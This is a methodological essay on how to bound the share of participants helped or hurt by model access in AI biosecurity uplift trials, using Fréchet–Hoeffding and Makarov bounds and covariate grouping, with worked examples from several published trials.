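In cell culture, 53 of 77 people succeeded with access and 42 of 76 succeeded without it. The average effect of 13.6 points is the lower limit on the share helped. The upper limit is 44.7%, the failure rate without access, because it is smaller than the 68.8% success rate with access. The limits are 31.2 points apart, which equals the failure rate with access. Both differences were calculated before rounding.

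The populations at the two ends look very different, although both would produce the trial's results. (Some figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

| Type | Fewest people helped | Most people helped |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds either way | 55.3% | 24.1% |
| Helped | 13.6% | 44.7% |
| Hurt | 0% | 31.2% |
| Fails either way | 31.2% | 0% |

Dividing the limits by the success rate with access puts the share of successes due to access between 19.7% and 65.0%, or about 10 to 34 of the access arm's 53 successes. The results fit equally well whether four in five of the people who succeeded with the model would have managed without it or almost two thirds of them would have failed. Access averted between 30.3% and 100% of the failures that would have occurred without it.

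The upper ends of these ranges are hard to believe because they require that everyone who failed with the model would have succeeded without it. But some participants stopped attending, and many of them would probably have dropped out of either arm. Scores on a reasoning test also predicted success at cell culture, which suggests that ability mattered regardless of access. The true share helped is probably some way below 44.7%, but we can't work out how far below from the two success rates.

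### All three core tasks: a null result with few successes

Four of 77 people with access to the models completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without access. The test for a benefit from access gave a p-value of 0.759, so the trial provides no evidence that access raised the success rate. The models may still have helped some people complete the tasks.

This doesn't follow, because the share helped could be anywhere from 0% to 5.2%. At the lower end, all four people who succeeded with access would have succeeded without it. At the upper end, all four succeeded because of the models, and the five who succeeded in the control arm would have failed with access. The share of successes due to access could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

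The Neyman null hypothesis, that the effects average out to zero, is easy to confuse with the Fisher null hypothesis, that the treatment affects nobody. As Zhang and Richardson explain, the Fisher hypothesis implies the Neyman hypothesis, but not the other way round. A comparison of success rates that finds no difference is therefore at best evidence for the Neyman hypothesis.

Even if a trial has a null result, with the same success rate in both arms, the model may have helped some participants. The share helped can be as large as the success rate or the failure rate, whichever is smaller. This upper bound is 50% of participants when half of each arm succeeds, but only 6% when the success rate is 6%.

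Such a result can't prove that the model helped anyone, either, because the lower limit on the share helped is zero whenever the average effect is zero or negative. Wu and colleagues criticize the reverse problem in medicine. Doctors usually adopt treatments that work on average, and for those treatments the lower limit on the share hurt is always zero, so it can't show that a treatment hurt anyone.

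For a safety evaluation, the upper limit may be more useful. Everyone the model helps must succeed with access, so when success is rare, the share helped must be small. In this trial, access turned failure into success for at most 5.2% of people, regardless of how outcomes with and without access are paired. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with access and 12% without it, which would have meant access helped at least 15% of people. The 5.2% limit is well below that, though it rests on only four successes.

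Rare success also limits how many people the model could have affected in either direction. Anyone whose result depends on access would succeed in exactly one of the two arms, so their share can't exceed the sum of the two success rates. Here the sum is 11.8%, which means access made no difference to the final result for at least 88.2% of people.

Zhang and Richardson simulate a trial of 50,000 patients in which a treatment cures 3%, hurts 1% and does nothing for the other 96%. About 3.0% recover with the treatment and 1.0% without it, and the trial is large enough to show clearly that the average effect is above zero. A significant average effect is therefore no evidence that a treatment affects most people.

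In that example, the true share helped equals the upper limit of 3%, because nobody would recover either way. This is much less strange than it would be in cell culture. When success is rare and mostly a matter of luck, hardly anyone would succeed in both arms, so the objection that only extreme populations reach the upper limit is much weaker. If each participant's two results on the core tasks were independent, the share helped would be 4.9%, just under the limit of 5.2%. If the same few able people would have succeeded in either arm, the share helped would be close to zero.

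The 5.2% limit is low partly because it covers only people who needed the models to complete all three core tasks within eight weeks. Someone who got through cell culture with a model's help but then failed at molecular cloning doesn't count as helped. The cell-culture results imply that the models helped at least 13.6% of people with that task, so they probably helped more people with part of the work than with all of it. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps across four of the tasks, and the completion rate was higher in the access arm for 21 of them.

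## Bounds for scored outcomes

Researchers can give each participant a score instead of a pass or fail, either by counting intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did, or by having experts grade a written plan. A participant's gain is their score with access minus their score without it, and it can be negative. A two-arm trial can't show how many people gained, but the distribution of scores in each arm puts bounds on that number, much as the two success rates do for pass-or-fail outcomes.

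Someone also has to choose a margin, which is the gain a person must exceed to count as helped. It can be zero, so that any improvement counts, or higher, such as ten points. Makarov bounds are the sharp limits on the share of people whose gain exceeds the margin.

### From Kolmogorov's question to treatment effects

Suppose we know the distribution of each of two uncertain quantities, but not their joint distribution. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov asked how high or low the probability could be that their sum stays below a given number. Makarov published the bounds in 1981, and Rüschendorf found them independently in 1982. In 1987 Frank, Nelsen and Schweizer gave a neater proof using copulas, which are functions that join two marginal distributions into a joint one. Williamson and Downs extended the bounds to differences, products and ratios in 1990. Since a gain is a difference, Fan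 and Park applied the result to randomized experiments in 2010, and many economists and statisticians have used their version since.

*Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (Zhang and Richardson, 2025) retraces this history and corrects an error in the 1990 formula for differences, which mishandles tied scores. Fan and Park's version carries over the error. The bounds are still valid, but one of them can be looser than necessary. The error makes no difference when outcomes are continuous and ties never happen. *Identifying the Distribution of Treatment Effects under Support Restrictions* (Kim, 2018) states the same formula under that assumption. The error matters in uplift trials because rubric points and counts of correct answers often produce ties.

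### Gaps between two curves

F1(c) is the fraction of people in the arm with access who score c or less, and F0(c) is the same fraction in the arm without access. These two cumulative curves, plotted against c, contain all the information about scores that a two-arm trial provides.

When the margin is zero, any cutoff c gives a lower limit on the share of people who gain. If 70% of people would score c or less without access but only 50% would with it, then access moves at least 20% of people from c or below to above c, and all of them gain. In general, the share who gain is at least F0(c) − F1(c), so the best lower limit comes from the cutoff where this difference is largest.

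The upper limit comes from people who cannot have gained. Anyone who would score c or more without access and c or less with it has not improved. If the percentages of people who meet each condition add up to more than 100%, some people must meet both, as in the pass-or-fail case. This overlap is at least F1(c) minus the fraction who score strictly below c without access. The upper limit again uses the cutoff that gives the largest figure.

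For a margin of m points, the same reasoning applies with the access cutoff moved up by m:

lower limit = largest value of F0(c) − F1(c + m)

upper limit = 1 − largest value of [F1(c + m) − share scoring below c without access]

If either maximum is negative, it counts as zero. On a graph, the calculation means sliding the access curve m points to the left and measuring the largest vertical gap in each direction.

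This argument shows that the share gaining can't lie outside the limits. Makarov and the others proved the harder result that combining several cutoffs, or using the curves in some cleverer way, can never narrow the limits.

### A rubric with four possible scores

Suppose graders score a task from 0 to 3, with these results.

| Score | Without access | With access | At or below this score, without | At or below this score, with | Below this score, without |
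|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 3 | 10% | 20% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The average score is 1.0 without access and 1.5 with it. Subtracting the fifth column from the fourth gives differences of 20, 20, 10 and 0 points. The largest difference sets the lower limit, so at least 20% of people gained. Subtracting the sixth column from the fifth gives 20, 10, 10 and 10 points. The largest difference here means that at least 20% of people did not gain, so at most 80% did.

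Both limits are attainable. Out of 100 people, 80 might get the same score with or without the model, while 10 rise from 0 to 2 and 10 from 0 to 3. Only 20 people would then gain, and the scores in each arm would match the table.

We can reach 80% with the method that Frank, Nelsen and Schweizer used. To leave as few people as possible unhelped, we first assign the 20 lowest access scores, all zeros, to the 20 people who would do best without access. We then match the remaining scores with and without access in order, from lowest to highest.

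| Number of people | Score without access | Score with access |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 |

Here 80 people gain one or two points each, and the 20 strongest people lose all their points. As with pass-or-fail outcomes, the upper limit is possible but implausible.

Swapping the arms in the formula gives limits of 0% and 50% on the share who lose points. With pass-or-fail outcomes, the share helped minus the share hurt always equals the average effect. This doesn't hold for scores, because one person's large gain can offset several people's small losses. The average gain is half a point in both populations above, but in the first 20% gain and nobody loses, while in the second 80% gain and 20% lose.

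The range from 20% to 80% is wide, and Kim considers such bounds often too wide to be informative in practice. The range is still narrower than the averages alone would allow. If we knew only that scores were whole numbers from 0 to 3 and that the averages were 1.0 and 1.5, the share gaining could be anywhere from 17% to 88%.

### The correction for tied scores

The upper limit uses the share of people scoring strictly *below* c without access, which is the height of the curve just before it jumps at c (the left limit). Fan and Park's formula uses the share scoring *at or below* c, which is the height after the jump.

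The older formula would give an upper limit of 100% in the example instead of 80%. The 100% limit is too high, because the fifth of people who score zero with access can't have gained from it.

Zhang and Richardson give a similar example with scores from 0 to 2. Without the treatment, 50% of people score 2, and with it, 70% score 0. At least 20% of people must be in both groups and therefore lose two points, but the older formula gives a minimum of 0%. The corrected range for the share of people who lose at least one point is 40% to 70%, while the older formula gives a minimum of 20%.

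The correction changes only the upper limit on the share of people who gain. Zhang and Richardson prove that the older lower limit was right, although its published proof was faulty.

When scores are whole numbers, analysts whose software uses the older formula can avoid the problem by setting the margin to 0.5. Gaining more than half a point is then the same as gaining more than zero points, and no two scores differ by exactly half a point, so ties no longer affect the bounds. The example again gives 20% to 80%.

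A pass-or-fail task is a score with two values, 0 and 1, so the corrected formula should return the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, and it does. At c = 0, the curves equal 1 − p0 and 1 − p1, and the gap between them gives a lower limit of p1 − p0. For the upper limit, c = 0 gives 1 − p1 and c = 1 gives p0. Subtracting the larger of these from 1 leaves the smaller of p1 and 1 − p0. Ruiz and Madrid Padilla also prove that the two kinds of bounds agree for pass-or-fail outcomes. With success rates of 60% and 40%, the older formula at a margin of zero would allow the share helped to reach 100%, although it can't exceed 60%.

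### One margin at a time

Raising the margin in the four-score example gives a different range for each size of gain.

| Size of gain | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 point | 20% | 80% |
| At least 2 points | 0% | 50% |
| 3 points | 0% | 20% |

Each row is sharp, but no single population reaches all three upper limits. If 80% of people gained at least one point, 50% at least two and 20% three, the gains would add up to 150 points per 100 people. The net gain implied by the averages is only 50 points, so the other 20 people would have to lose a total of 100 points, but they can lose at most three points each, or 60 in total.

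In statistical terms, Makarov bounds are pointwise sharp but not uniformly sharp. Uniform sharpness would require a single joint distribution that reaches the bound at every margin. Ruiz and Madrid Padilla credit Firpo and Ridder with showing that Makarov bounds are not uniformly sharp and with finding tighter bounds that apply to several margins jointly.

Researchers can safely quote the range for a margin chosen beforehand. They can also quote several ranges, as long as readers don't assume that the upper limits can all be reached at once. It would be wrong, for example, to add up the upper limits to find the largest possible total gain.

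Zhang and Richardson show that some population always reaches each limit exactly when at least one arm's scores are discrete, as rubric points are, but that populations may only come arbitrarily close to a limit when scores are continuous in both arms.

Their continuous example can be recast as an uplift trial in which scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1 in both arms. The access and control curves are identical, so the average effect is zero, yet the upper limit on the share of people who gain is 100%.

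For example, suppose 100 people would score 1 through 100 without access, each with a different whole-number score. With access, the person who would have scored 100 drops to 1 and everyone else gains a point. The list of scores is unchanged, but 99 of the 100 people gained. By contrast, in a pass-or-fail trial with equal success rates, the share helped cannot exceed 50%.

The 99 gains are only one point each, so a larger margin makes the result much less puzzling. The upper limit falls to 89% for gains of more than ten points and to 49% for gains of more than 50 points. A margin of zero on a fine scale therefore makes the upper limit nearly useless. It is better to set the margin at the smallest gain that would matter for the risk under study.

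### Beating a stranger's score

Researchers sometimes report how often a randomly chosen person from the access arm outscores one from the control arm. This figure is closely related to the Mann–Whitney test, a common way to compare two groups without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. A figure of 67% does not show that access helped two thirds of people, because it compares the scores of different people.

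Here are three imaginary people for whom that would be badly wrong.

| Participant | Score without access | Score with access | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| Hugo | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Ines | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

There are nine ways to pair an access score with a control score. Gita's access score of 4 is higher than all three control scores, Hugo's 1.5 is higher than only the 1, and Ines's 2.5 is higher than the 1 and the 2. The access score is therefore higher in six of the nine pairings, or 67%, even though access hurt two of the three people. Leaving out the three pairings of a person with themselves is even more misleading, because the access score is higher in five of the remaining six. Ruiz and Madrid Padilla cite Hand (1992) and Fay and colleagues (2018) among those who have distinguished the share of pairings in which the access score is higher from the share of people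 who gain.

Sorted from lowest to highest, the access scores for Gita, Hugo and Ines are 1.5, 2.5 and 4, and their control scores are 1, 2 and 3. From these two lists, the Makarov bounds show only that the share who gained is between one third and 100%. The true share is one third. If Gita had scored 1.5 with access, Hugo 2.5 and Ines 4, the lists would have been the same, but all three would have gained.

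Under the four-score rubric, if participants with access are paired at random with participants without it, the one with access scores higher in 51% of pairs, lower in 24% and the same in 25%. If each person's scores with and without access were unrelated, 51% would also be the share of people who score higher with access, but for most tasks the two scores are probably related.

### Average scores in the Mythos Preview trial

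Calculating Makarov bounds requires the full distribution of scores in each arm. Published summaries may give only averages, from which we can infer much less. A trial of Claude Mythos Preview, described in Anthropic's system card for the model, is a good example.

The participants were PhD-level biologists with no background in biological weapons or defense. They had 16 hours to write a detailed virology protocol, which graders marked against a 96-point rubric. The rubric also listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. Six people had only the internet, ten also had the older Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a version of Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards. The model also produced five protocols in agentic runs, working by itself with software tools, so those five don't belong in any count of people helped.

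Anthropic reports that participants with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than those with only the internet. Secondhand accounts give average scores, as fractions of the maximum, of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, but the text of the system card contains neither number. *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of that part of the card, instead puts the control average at 0.27. That may be a slip, since 0.27 is the difference between 0.64 and 0.37. The calculations below therefore use 0.64 and 0.37 only as an illustration.

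On a scale from 0 to 1, nobody can gain more than 1, so an average gain of 0.27 requires at least 27% of people to have gained. The share is exactly 27% if, out of 100 people, 27 go from 0 to 1, 37 score 1 either way and 36 score 0 either way. At the other extreme, everyone might go from 0.37 to 0.64. The averages alone therefore allow any share from 27% to 100%. If the control average was really 0.27, the range would be 37% to 100%.

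The lower limit also depends on the margin a gain must exceed to count. If the margin is 0.1, people who don't exceed it could still have gained up to 0.1 each, so fewer people need larger gains to produce the average of 0.27. The lower limit drops to (0.27 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1), or about 19%, while the upper limit stays at 100%.

Neither extreme is realistic for a dozen biologists. No participant produced a complete protocol, which rules out the scenario where many people have perfect scores. One more published number would help. For example, if we knew that nobody with access could score above 0.8, no gain could exceed 0.8, and the lower limit would rise from 27% to 34%.

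The counts of critical failures are more informative about the danger. Protocols written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. The best protocol had two. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 as notable.

Suppose success means a protocol with no critical failures. None of the twelve people with Mythos Preview succeeded, so the model helped none of them succeed, whatever happened in the control arm. At most two of the twelve met a weaker standard of fewer than four critical failures, so the estimated share of people whom access brought up to that standard is at most 17%. With only twelve people, that estimate is rough.

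So the model could have improved everyone's score and still brought nobody to a working protocol. People who hear that it "helped" need to know whether it raised scores or brought more people to a working protocol. For a decision about catastrophic misuse, the pass mark seems more relevant than the average, though a rise in the average may be a sign that people will soon reach the pass mark.

Anthropic later ran a chemistry trial of Claude Mythos 5 in which seven PhD chemists had the model and three had only the internet. The model's system card describes "significant uplift" over the control group and reports that ratings of uplift clustered at "moderate". These ratings are judgments, possibly well-informed ones, of how much the model contributed to a piece of work. No rater or participant saw what the same chemist would have produced without the model, so the ratings can't replace the missing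 scores.

### The 4.16-fold accuracy ratio

The headline result of the trial by Zhang and colleagues is a 4.16-fold improvement in novices' accuracy. This ratio doesn't determine the share of attempts helped, because it omits the starting accuracy. A fourfold improvement could be a rise from 1% to 4%, in which case access must have helped at least 3% of attempts, or from 20% to 80%, in which case it must have helped at least 60%.

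The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the accuracy. The confidence interval that Zhang and colleagues attach to it is for an odds ratio. They also put adjusted accuracy at about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, which is roughly a 3.5-fold rise in accuracy but a fourfold rise in the odds.

The two accuracies are more useful than the ratio. If we treat each attempt at a question as a pass or a fail, access turned between 12% and 17% of attempts from wrong to right. The range is narrow because novices without models rarely answered correctly.

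But this is a share of attempts, and the question was about people. Someone who answers many questions has a personal accuracy between 0 and 1, so the argument from the Mythos Preview trial applies. An average rise of 12 points could come from everyone improving from 5% to 17%, or from 12% of people going from no correct answers to all correct answers while nobody else changed. The share of people who improved could therefore be anywhere between 12% and 100%, even though the same two numbers limit the share of attempts to a five-point range.

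In this study, ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without models from one task to the next. Another 47, with technical backgrounds, worked in only one condition, typically on a single coding task. The ten therefore provide some evidence about how the same person performs with and without models, though on different questions, and pooling everyone into one ratio hides that evidence.

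Results for the separate question sets are easier to interpret. On the Virology Capabilities Test, where each question has several correct options, average accuracy was 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. Access to models therefore turned between 22.6% and 27.7% of attempts from wrong to right. On the similar Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, so the share was between 30.9% and 41.3%.

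On one of the eight sets, a long virology exercise, the average score was slightly lower with models (0.534) than without them (0.582). Zhang and colleagues suspect that access made little difference because they had given all participants the key research paper, so nobody needed help finding it. The models did not receive the paper, the instructions to participants accidentally omitted a required section, and the models sometimes refused to help. On their own, the averages are consistent with anything from nobody gaining to almost 95% of people gaining slightly while the rest did far worse.

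## Whether prior expertise and other covariates narrow the bounds

The bounds so far use only each participant's arm and outcome. Researchers usually know more, such as how much biology someone has studied or how they scored on an entry test. Facts like these are pretreatment covariates if researchers record them before assigning anyone to an arm. Researchers can use a covariate to sort participants into groups, calculate bounds within each group, and average the results, weighting each group by its size. The averaged range is never wider than the original and can be much narrower. But prior expertise, which seems the obvious covariate for an uplift trial, sometimes doesn't narrow it at all.

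Sorting people this way is valid because random assignment makes the arms comparable within each group, apart from chance. Random assignment doesn't ensure this for groups based on facts that researchers record after assignment, since access may have changed those facts. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues already had their assigned tools when they did the opening pipetting exercise, and the median number of attempts needed to succeed was five with the models and eight without. Using early pipetting success as a measure of practical skill therefore doesn't pick out the same sort of person in the two arms.

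### Novices and experienced people

Suppose half of a trial's participants are novices and the other half have done similar work before.

| | Without access (p0) | With access (p1) | Share helped | Share hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 40% | 30% to 40% | 0% to 10% |
| Experienced | 80% | 90% | 10% to 20% | 0% to 10% |
| Everyone, ignoring experience | 45% | 65% | 20% to 55% | 0% to 35% |
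| Everyone, averaging the two groups | 45% | 65% | 20% to 30% | 0% to 10% |

The same people and the same results now give a range of 10 points instead of 35.

The upper limit falls because many novices can't have been helped. Among novices, 90% would fail without access and 60% would fail with it. These figures add up to 150%, so at least 50% of novices, or 25% of all participants, would fail both with and without access. The pooled failure rates are 55% without access and 35% with it, which add up to only 90%, so they don't show that anyone would fail in both cases. Subtracting the 25% from the pooled upper limit of 55% gives 30%.

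The ranges for the separate groups can be useful on their own because the researchers chose to split the study evenly between novices and experienced people. Kallus notes that shares like these describe the people in the study, who may differ from the population of interest, and that reweighting solves the problem if the covariates account for the difference. With the same group results, the share helped in a population that is 90% novices would be between 28% and 38%.

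### Why grouping never widens the range

Within a group, the lower limit on the share helped is the group's average effect or zero, whichever is larger. The average of these limits across groups can't be negative, and it is at least as large as the average of the groups' effects, which is the effect in the whole trial. So it is at least as high as the pooled lower limit.

Each group's upper limit can't exceed either its success rate with access or its failure rate without access. The average of the groups' upper limits therefore can't exceed either rate for the whole trial, so it can't exceed the pooled upper limit, which is the smaller of the two.

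Both arguments are cases of Jensen's inequality, a general result about averaging before or after applying a curved or kinked function. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) use it in *Path-specific harm decomposition* to show that the same holds for scored outcomes.

Kallus proves that the averaged limits are also sharp. For each group, as before, some population reaches that group's limit. Nothing in the trial data ties the pairing of results in one group to the pairing in another, so we can combine these extreme populations into one that reaches the averaged limit.

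So splitting the groups further, say by adding a second covariate, can't widen the true range either. But success rates in real data are only estimates, and chance differences among many small groups can make the range look narrower than it is.

### When grouping narrows the range

Grouping participants raises the lower limit exactly when access raises the success rate in some groups and lowers it in others. It reduces the upper limit exactly when p0 + p1 is above 100% in some groups and below 100% in others.

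If access raises the success rate in every group, each group's lower limit is its average effect. These average out to the effect in the whole trial, so the lower limit stays the same. Similarly, if the two success rates add up to less than 100% in every group, each group's upper limit is its success rate with access. These average out to p1, so the upper limit doesn't change either.

Here are three trials, each with equal numbers of novices and experienced people. The first is the one above.

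| Novices, without and with access | Experienced, without and with access | Share helped, ignoring experience | Share helped, using experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 40% | 80% and 90% | 20% to 55% | 20% to 30% |
| 10% and 40% | 80% and 70% | 10% to 55% | 15% to 30% |
| 5% and 15% | 30% and 60% | 20% to 37.5% | 20% to 37.5% |

In the second trial, access lowers experienced people's success rate by 10 points, so the model must have hurt at least 10% of them, or 5% of all participants. The share helped exceeds the share hurt by the average effect, which is 10 points, so the model helped at least 15% of participants. Accounting for experience narrows the range for the share hurt from 0–45% to 5–20%.

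With the right covariate, the lower limit on the share hurt can be above zero even when the model helps on average. This partly answers the earlier complaint that the limit is always zero in such cases, but we still wouldn't know which of the experienced people the model hurt.

In the third trial, accounting for experience doesn't narrow the range at all, though most researchers would call it an important variable. Experienced people are six times as likely as novices to succeed without access, and access raises their success rate by 30 points, compared with 10 for novices. The range stays the same because access helps on average in both groups, and in each group the success rates with and without access add up to less than 100% (20% for novices and 90% for experienced people).

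The usual subgroup analysis tests whether the effect differs between groups, which doesn't establish whether splitting people into those groups narrows the bounds. The lower bound rises only if the effect changes direction between groups, so a difference in size isn't enough. The upper bound can fall even if the effect is the same size in every group.

Covariates can also narrow the bounds less when tasks are hard. For the three core tasks in the Active Site trial, the overall success rates with and without access add up to about 12%. The upper limit of 5.2% could fall only if some group's rates added up to more than 100%, and such a group would contain fewer than 12% of participants. Researchers would have to identify, before the trial, a few people who would probably complete all three tasks with or without a model. The range is already narrow in such cases, so failing to narrow it further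 matters less. Covariates can narrow the bounds most when about half of people succeed.

### What makes a covariate useful

The width of each group's range is the smallest of its two success rates and two failure rates, and the width for the whole trial is the average of the group widths. A covariate therefore narrows the range by sorting people into groups where the result is nearly certain in at least one arm.

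The covariates can settle the result in different arms for different groups. Suppose novices never succeed without access and 35% of them succeed with it, while experienced people always succeed with access and 70% of them succeed without it. The model then helped exactly 35% of novices and 30% of experienced people, even though nobody could predict which novices would succeed with it. This is Kallus's earlier condition applied group by group. The range shrinks to a single value only if the covariates settle the result in one arm or the other for practically everyone.

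For pass-or-fail tasks, suppose we use the covariate to guess whether each person would succeed without access. The range for the share helped can't be wider than the error rate of the best such guess. If that guess is right for 90% of people, the range is at most 10 percentage points wide. The same limit applies to guesses about whether each person would succeed with access.

Kallus's simulation shows how demanding this is. Half of the simulated people succeed in each arm, so without covariates the share hurt could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. The covariates divide people into four equal groups, and a setting controls how strongly a person's group determines their results. At the weakest setting, the range stays at 0% to 50%. At the strongest, the groups match the four types of participant, and the range narrows toward 25%.

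Kallus's formulas also give the ranges for the settings in between. If the covariates predict each result correctly 75% of the time, the share harmed is between 12.5% and 37.5%, and at 90% it is between 20% and 30%. The ranges for the share helped are the same because the average effect is zero in this simulation. Kallus designed the groups so that covariates could narrow the ranges this much, and real covariates won't usually match the four types so closely.

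The best covariate for an uplift trial is probably a pre-test, in which everyone tries the same task without the model before assignment. It measures almost exactly what we want to predict, including traits that a questionnaire about education would miss, such as patience and manual skill. Here is how one might work in a trial where 60% of people succeed with access to the model and 40% succeed without it.

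| Pre-test result | Share of participants | Without access | With access | Share helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 40% | 85% | 90% | 5% to 15% |
| Failed | 60% | 10% | 40% | 30% to 40% |
| Everyone | 100% | 40% | 60% | 20% to 30% |

Without the pre-test, the range would be 20% to 60%.

These numbers rest on the assumption that people's results are fairly consistent. If success were mostly luck, someone who passed the pre-test would be little more likely than anyone else to pass later, and the pre-test would barely narrow the range.

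The main drawback of a pre-test is the time it takes. A pre-test is practical when the task is a set of questions that takes an hour, but in the control arm of the Active Site trial, it took about 45 days for half of the participants to succeed at cell culture. A pre-test on the full task would nearly double the length of the trial, and more people would presumably drop out.

People also learn from the pre-test. Someone who has already spent weeks on cell culture is no longer a novice, so the trial would measure how much the model helps people with some practice, which may not be what a safety evaluation is meant to measure. Researchers can reduce the problem by using a shorter or slightly different task and withholding the results, but the pre-test will then predict less well. I expect a short exercise on one step of the work to be a reasonable compromise for most laboratory trials, though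 researchers would need a pilot study to check that it predicts anything.

### Experience and reasoning in the Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues checked whether several characteristics predicted success at cell culture, the task with the widest range for the share of people helped (13.6% to 44.7%). They reported odds ratios, which here compare the odds of success for two people one standard deviation apart on a characteristic. An odds ratio of 1 means the characteristic doesn't predict success.

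| Measure | Both arms together | Control arm | Access arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior biology experience | 1.02 | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| Prior experience with language models | 1.05 | 1.35 | 0.78 |
| Nonverbal reasoning | 1.91 | 1.95 | 1.84 |

Prior biology experience barely predicted success (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.43). It appeared to help people slightly in the control arm and hold them back slightly in the access arm, but the difference between the arms could easily be chance (p = 0.27). If the separate estimates for the two arms were accurate, access would lower the success rate of the most experienced participants. That would raise the lower limit on the share helped by less than one percentage point, on a rough calculation, and leave the upper limit unchanged.

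This is weak evidence about expertise in general, because all the participants were novices. On a 30-point scale of biology experience, the average was 4.4 in the control arm and 5.0 in the access arm. A covariate can't narrow the bounds much when nearly all participants have similar values. Expertise might narrow them much more in a trial that recruited both novices and working biologists.

Nonverbal reasoning did predict success, about equally well in both arms. The effect of access showed no sign of depending on it (p = 0.90), so nonverbal reasoning gives no reason to raise the lower limit. It can still reduce the upper limit if the two arms' success rates among people with low scores add up to less than 100%.

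Hong and colleagues did not calculate bounds by reasoning score, but their published odds ratios allow a rough estimate. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve, that the log odds of success rise linearly with the score, and that the average success rates match the observed 68.8% with access and 55.3% without. The two success rates then add up to less than 100% for about a fifth of participants. For example, someone 1.5 standard deviations below the average score would have about a 48% chance of success with access and 32% without it, so at least 20% of such people would fail either way.

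Averaged over everyone, this lowers the upper limit from 44.7% to about 41%, which still leaves a range 28 points wide. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.24 to 2.94. The same calculation lowers the upper limit by almost nothing at 1.24 and by eight to nine points at 2.94.

Even this modest gain is doubtful, because the researchers gave the reasoning test at the end of the trial. Average scores were similar in the two arms (114.4 with access and 115.5 without), and eight weeks with a chatbot seems unlikely to change how well people solve visual puzzles. Missing scores are a bigger problem, because only 127 of the 153 participants took the test and people who left early counted as failures. Among the 128 who attended regularly, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. With those rates, the calculation lowers the upper limit by less than one point.

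Giving the reasoning test before assignment would have fixed both problems. Such a test costs much less than a pre-test on cell culture, and it doesn't teach participants the task.

### Scored outcomes

When outcomes are scores, grouping participants can narrow the range even if access helps on average in every group. On the earlier rubric, with scores from 0 to 3, the share of people who gained was between 20% and 80%. Suppose half of the participants were novices, with these results.

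| Score | Novices without access | Novices with access | Experienced without access | Experienced with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 30% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 40% |

The Makarov bounds are 30% to 60% for novices and 20% to 80% for experienced people, which average to 25% to 70%.

The lower limit rises from 20% to 25% because the two groups have different best cutoffs. For novices, the gap between people with and without access is largest at the bottom of the scale, where access cuts the share scoring zero from 70% to 40%. For experienced people, the largest gap is 20 points, further up the scale. The pooled calculation uses one cutoff for everybody, so it misses part of the gain in one group or the other. In general, a limit doesn't change if a single cutoff gives the largest gap in every group, or if no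 cutoff gives a positive gap in any group.

The drawback of using covariates is that researchers must estimate the whole distribution of scores for each kind of participant in each arm. The simple approach is to put these estimates into the Makarov formula, but any errors in them then carry straight over to the bounds. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of the Treatment Effect* (Melnychuk, Feuerriegel and van der Schaar, 2024) develops a machine-learning method that is less sensitive to such errors. An uplift trial with a few dozen participants is too small for much of this estimation, and can probably support two or three broad groups at most.

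An early OpenAI trial, published in January 2024, had a suitable design. It tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts who had doctorates and 50 students, comparing people who had the model with people who had only the internet. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the average accuracy of answers by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. It raised average completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now so far behind the best models that the results are mainly of historical interest.

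If we treat the estimates as exact, the argument used for the Mythos Preview averages implies that at least 8.8% of experts and 2.5% of students gained accuracy. That averages to 5.65% of all participants, the same lower bound implied by the pooled average gain of 0.565 points. Splitting the averages by expertise doesn't raise the bound here because both groups improved. The full distributions of scores might have been more informative.

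### Covariates in trials outside AI

Medical trials show how wide the range can be without covariates. In *Constructing a Confidence Interval for the Fraction Who Benefit from Treatment*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2017) studied a 500-patient trial of a new treatment for severe stroke. Their 95% confidence intervals for the share of patients who benefited, which allow for both sampling error and the unknown pairing of patients' results with and without the treatment, were as follows:

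| Outcome | After 30 days | After 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1% to 18% | 5% to 34% |
| Disability | 0% to 64% | 3% to 86% |

These intervals use only each patient's arm and outcome, so they don't show how much covariates could narrow the bounds. If doctors could correctly predict for 90% of patients whether they would be alive after 180 days without the new treatment, the range for deaths would be at most 10 percentage points wide before allowing for sampling error, compared with 29 points for the interval above.

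Kallus used covariates in a reanalysis of a French experiment with unemployed people. The experiment compared standard benefits with publicly run and privately run job counselling, and success meant finding work within six months. Without covariates, the lower bound on the share of people hurt was zero for a move from standard benefits to either kind of counselling, and for a move from private to public counselling.

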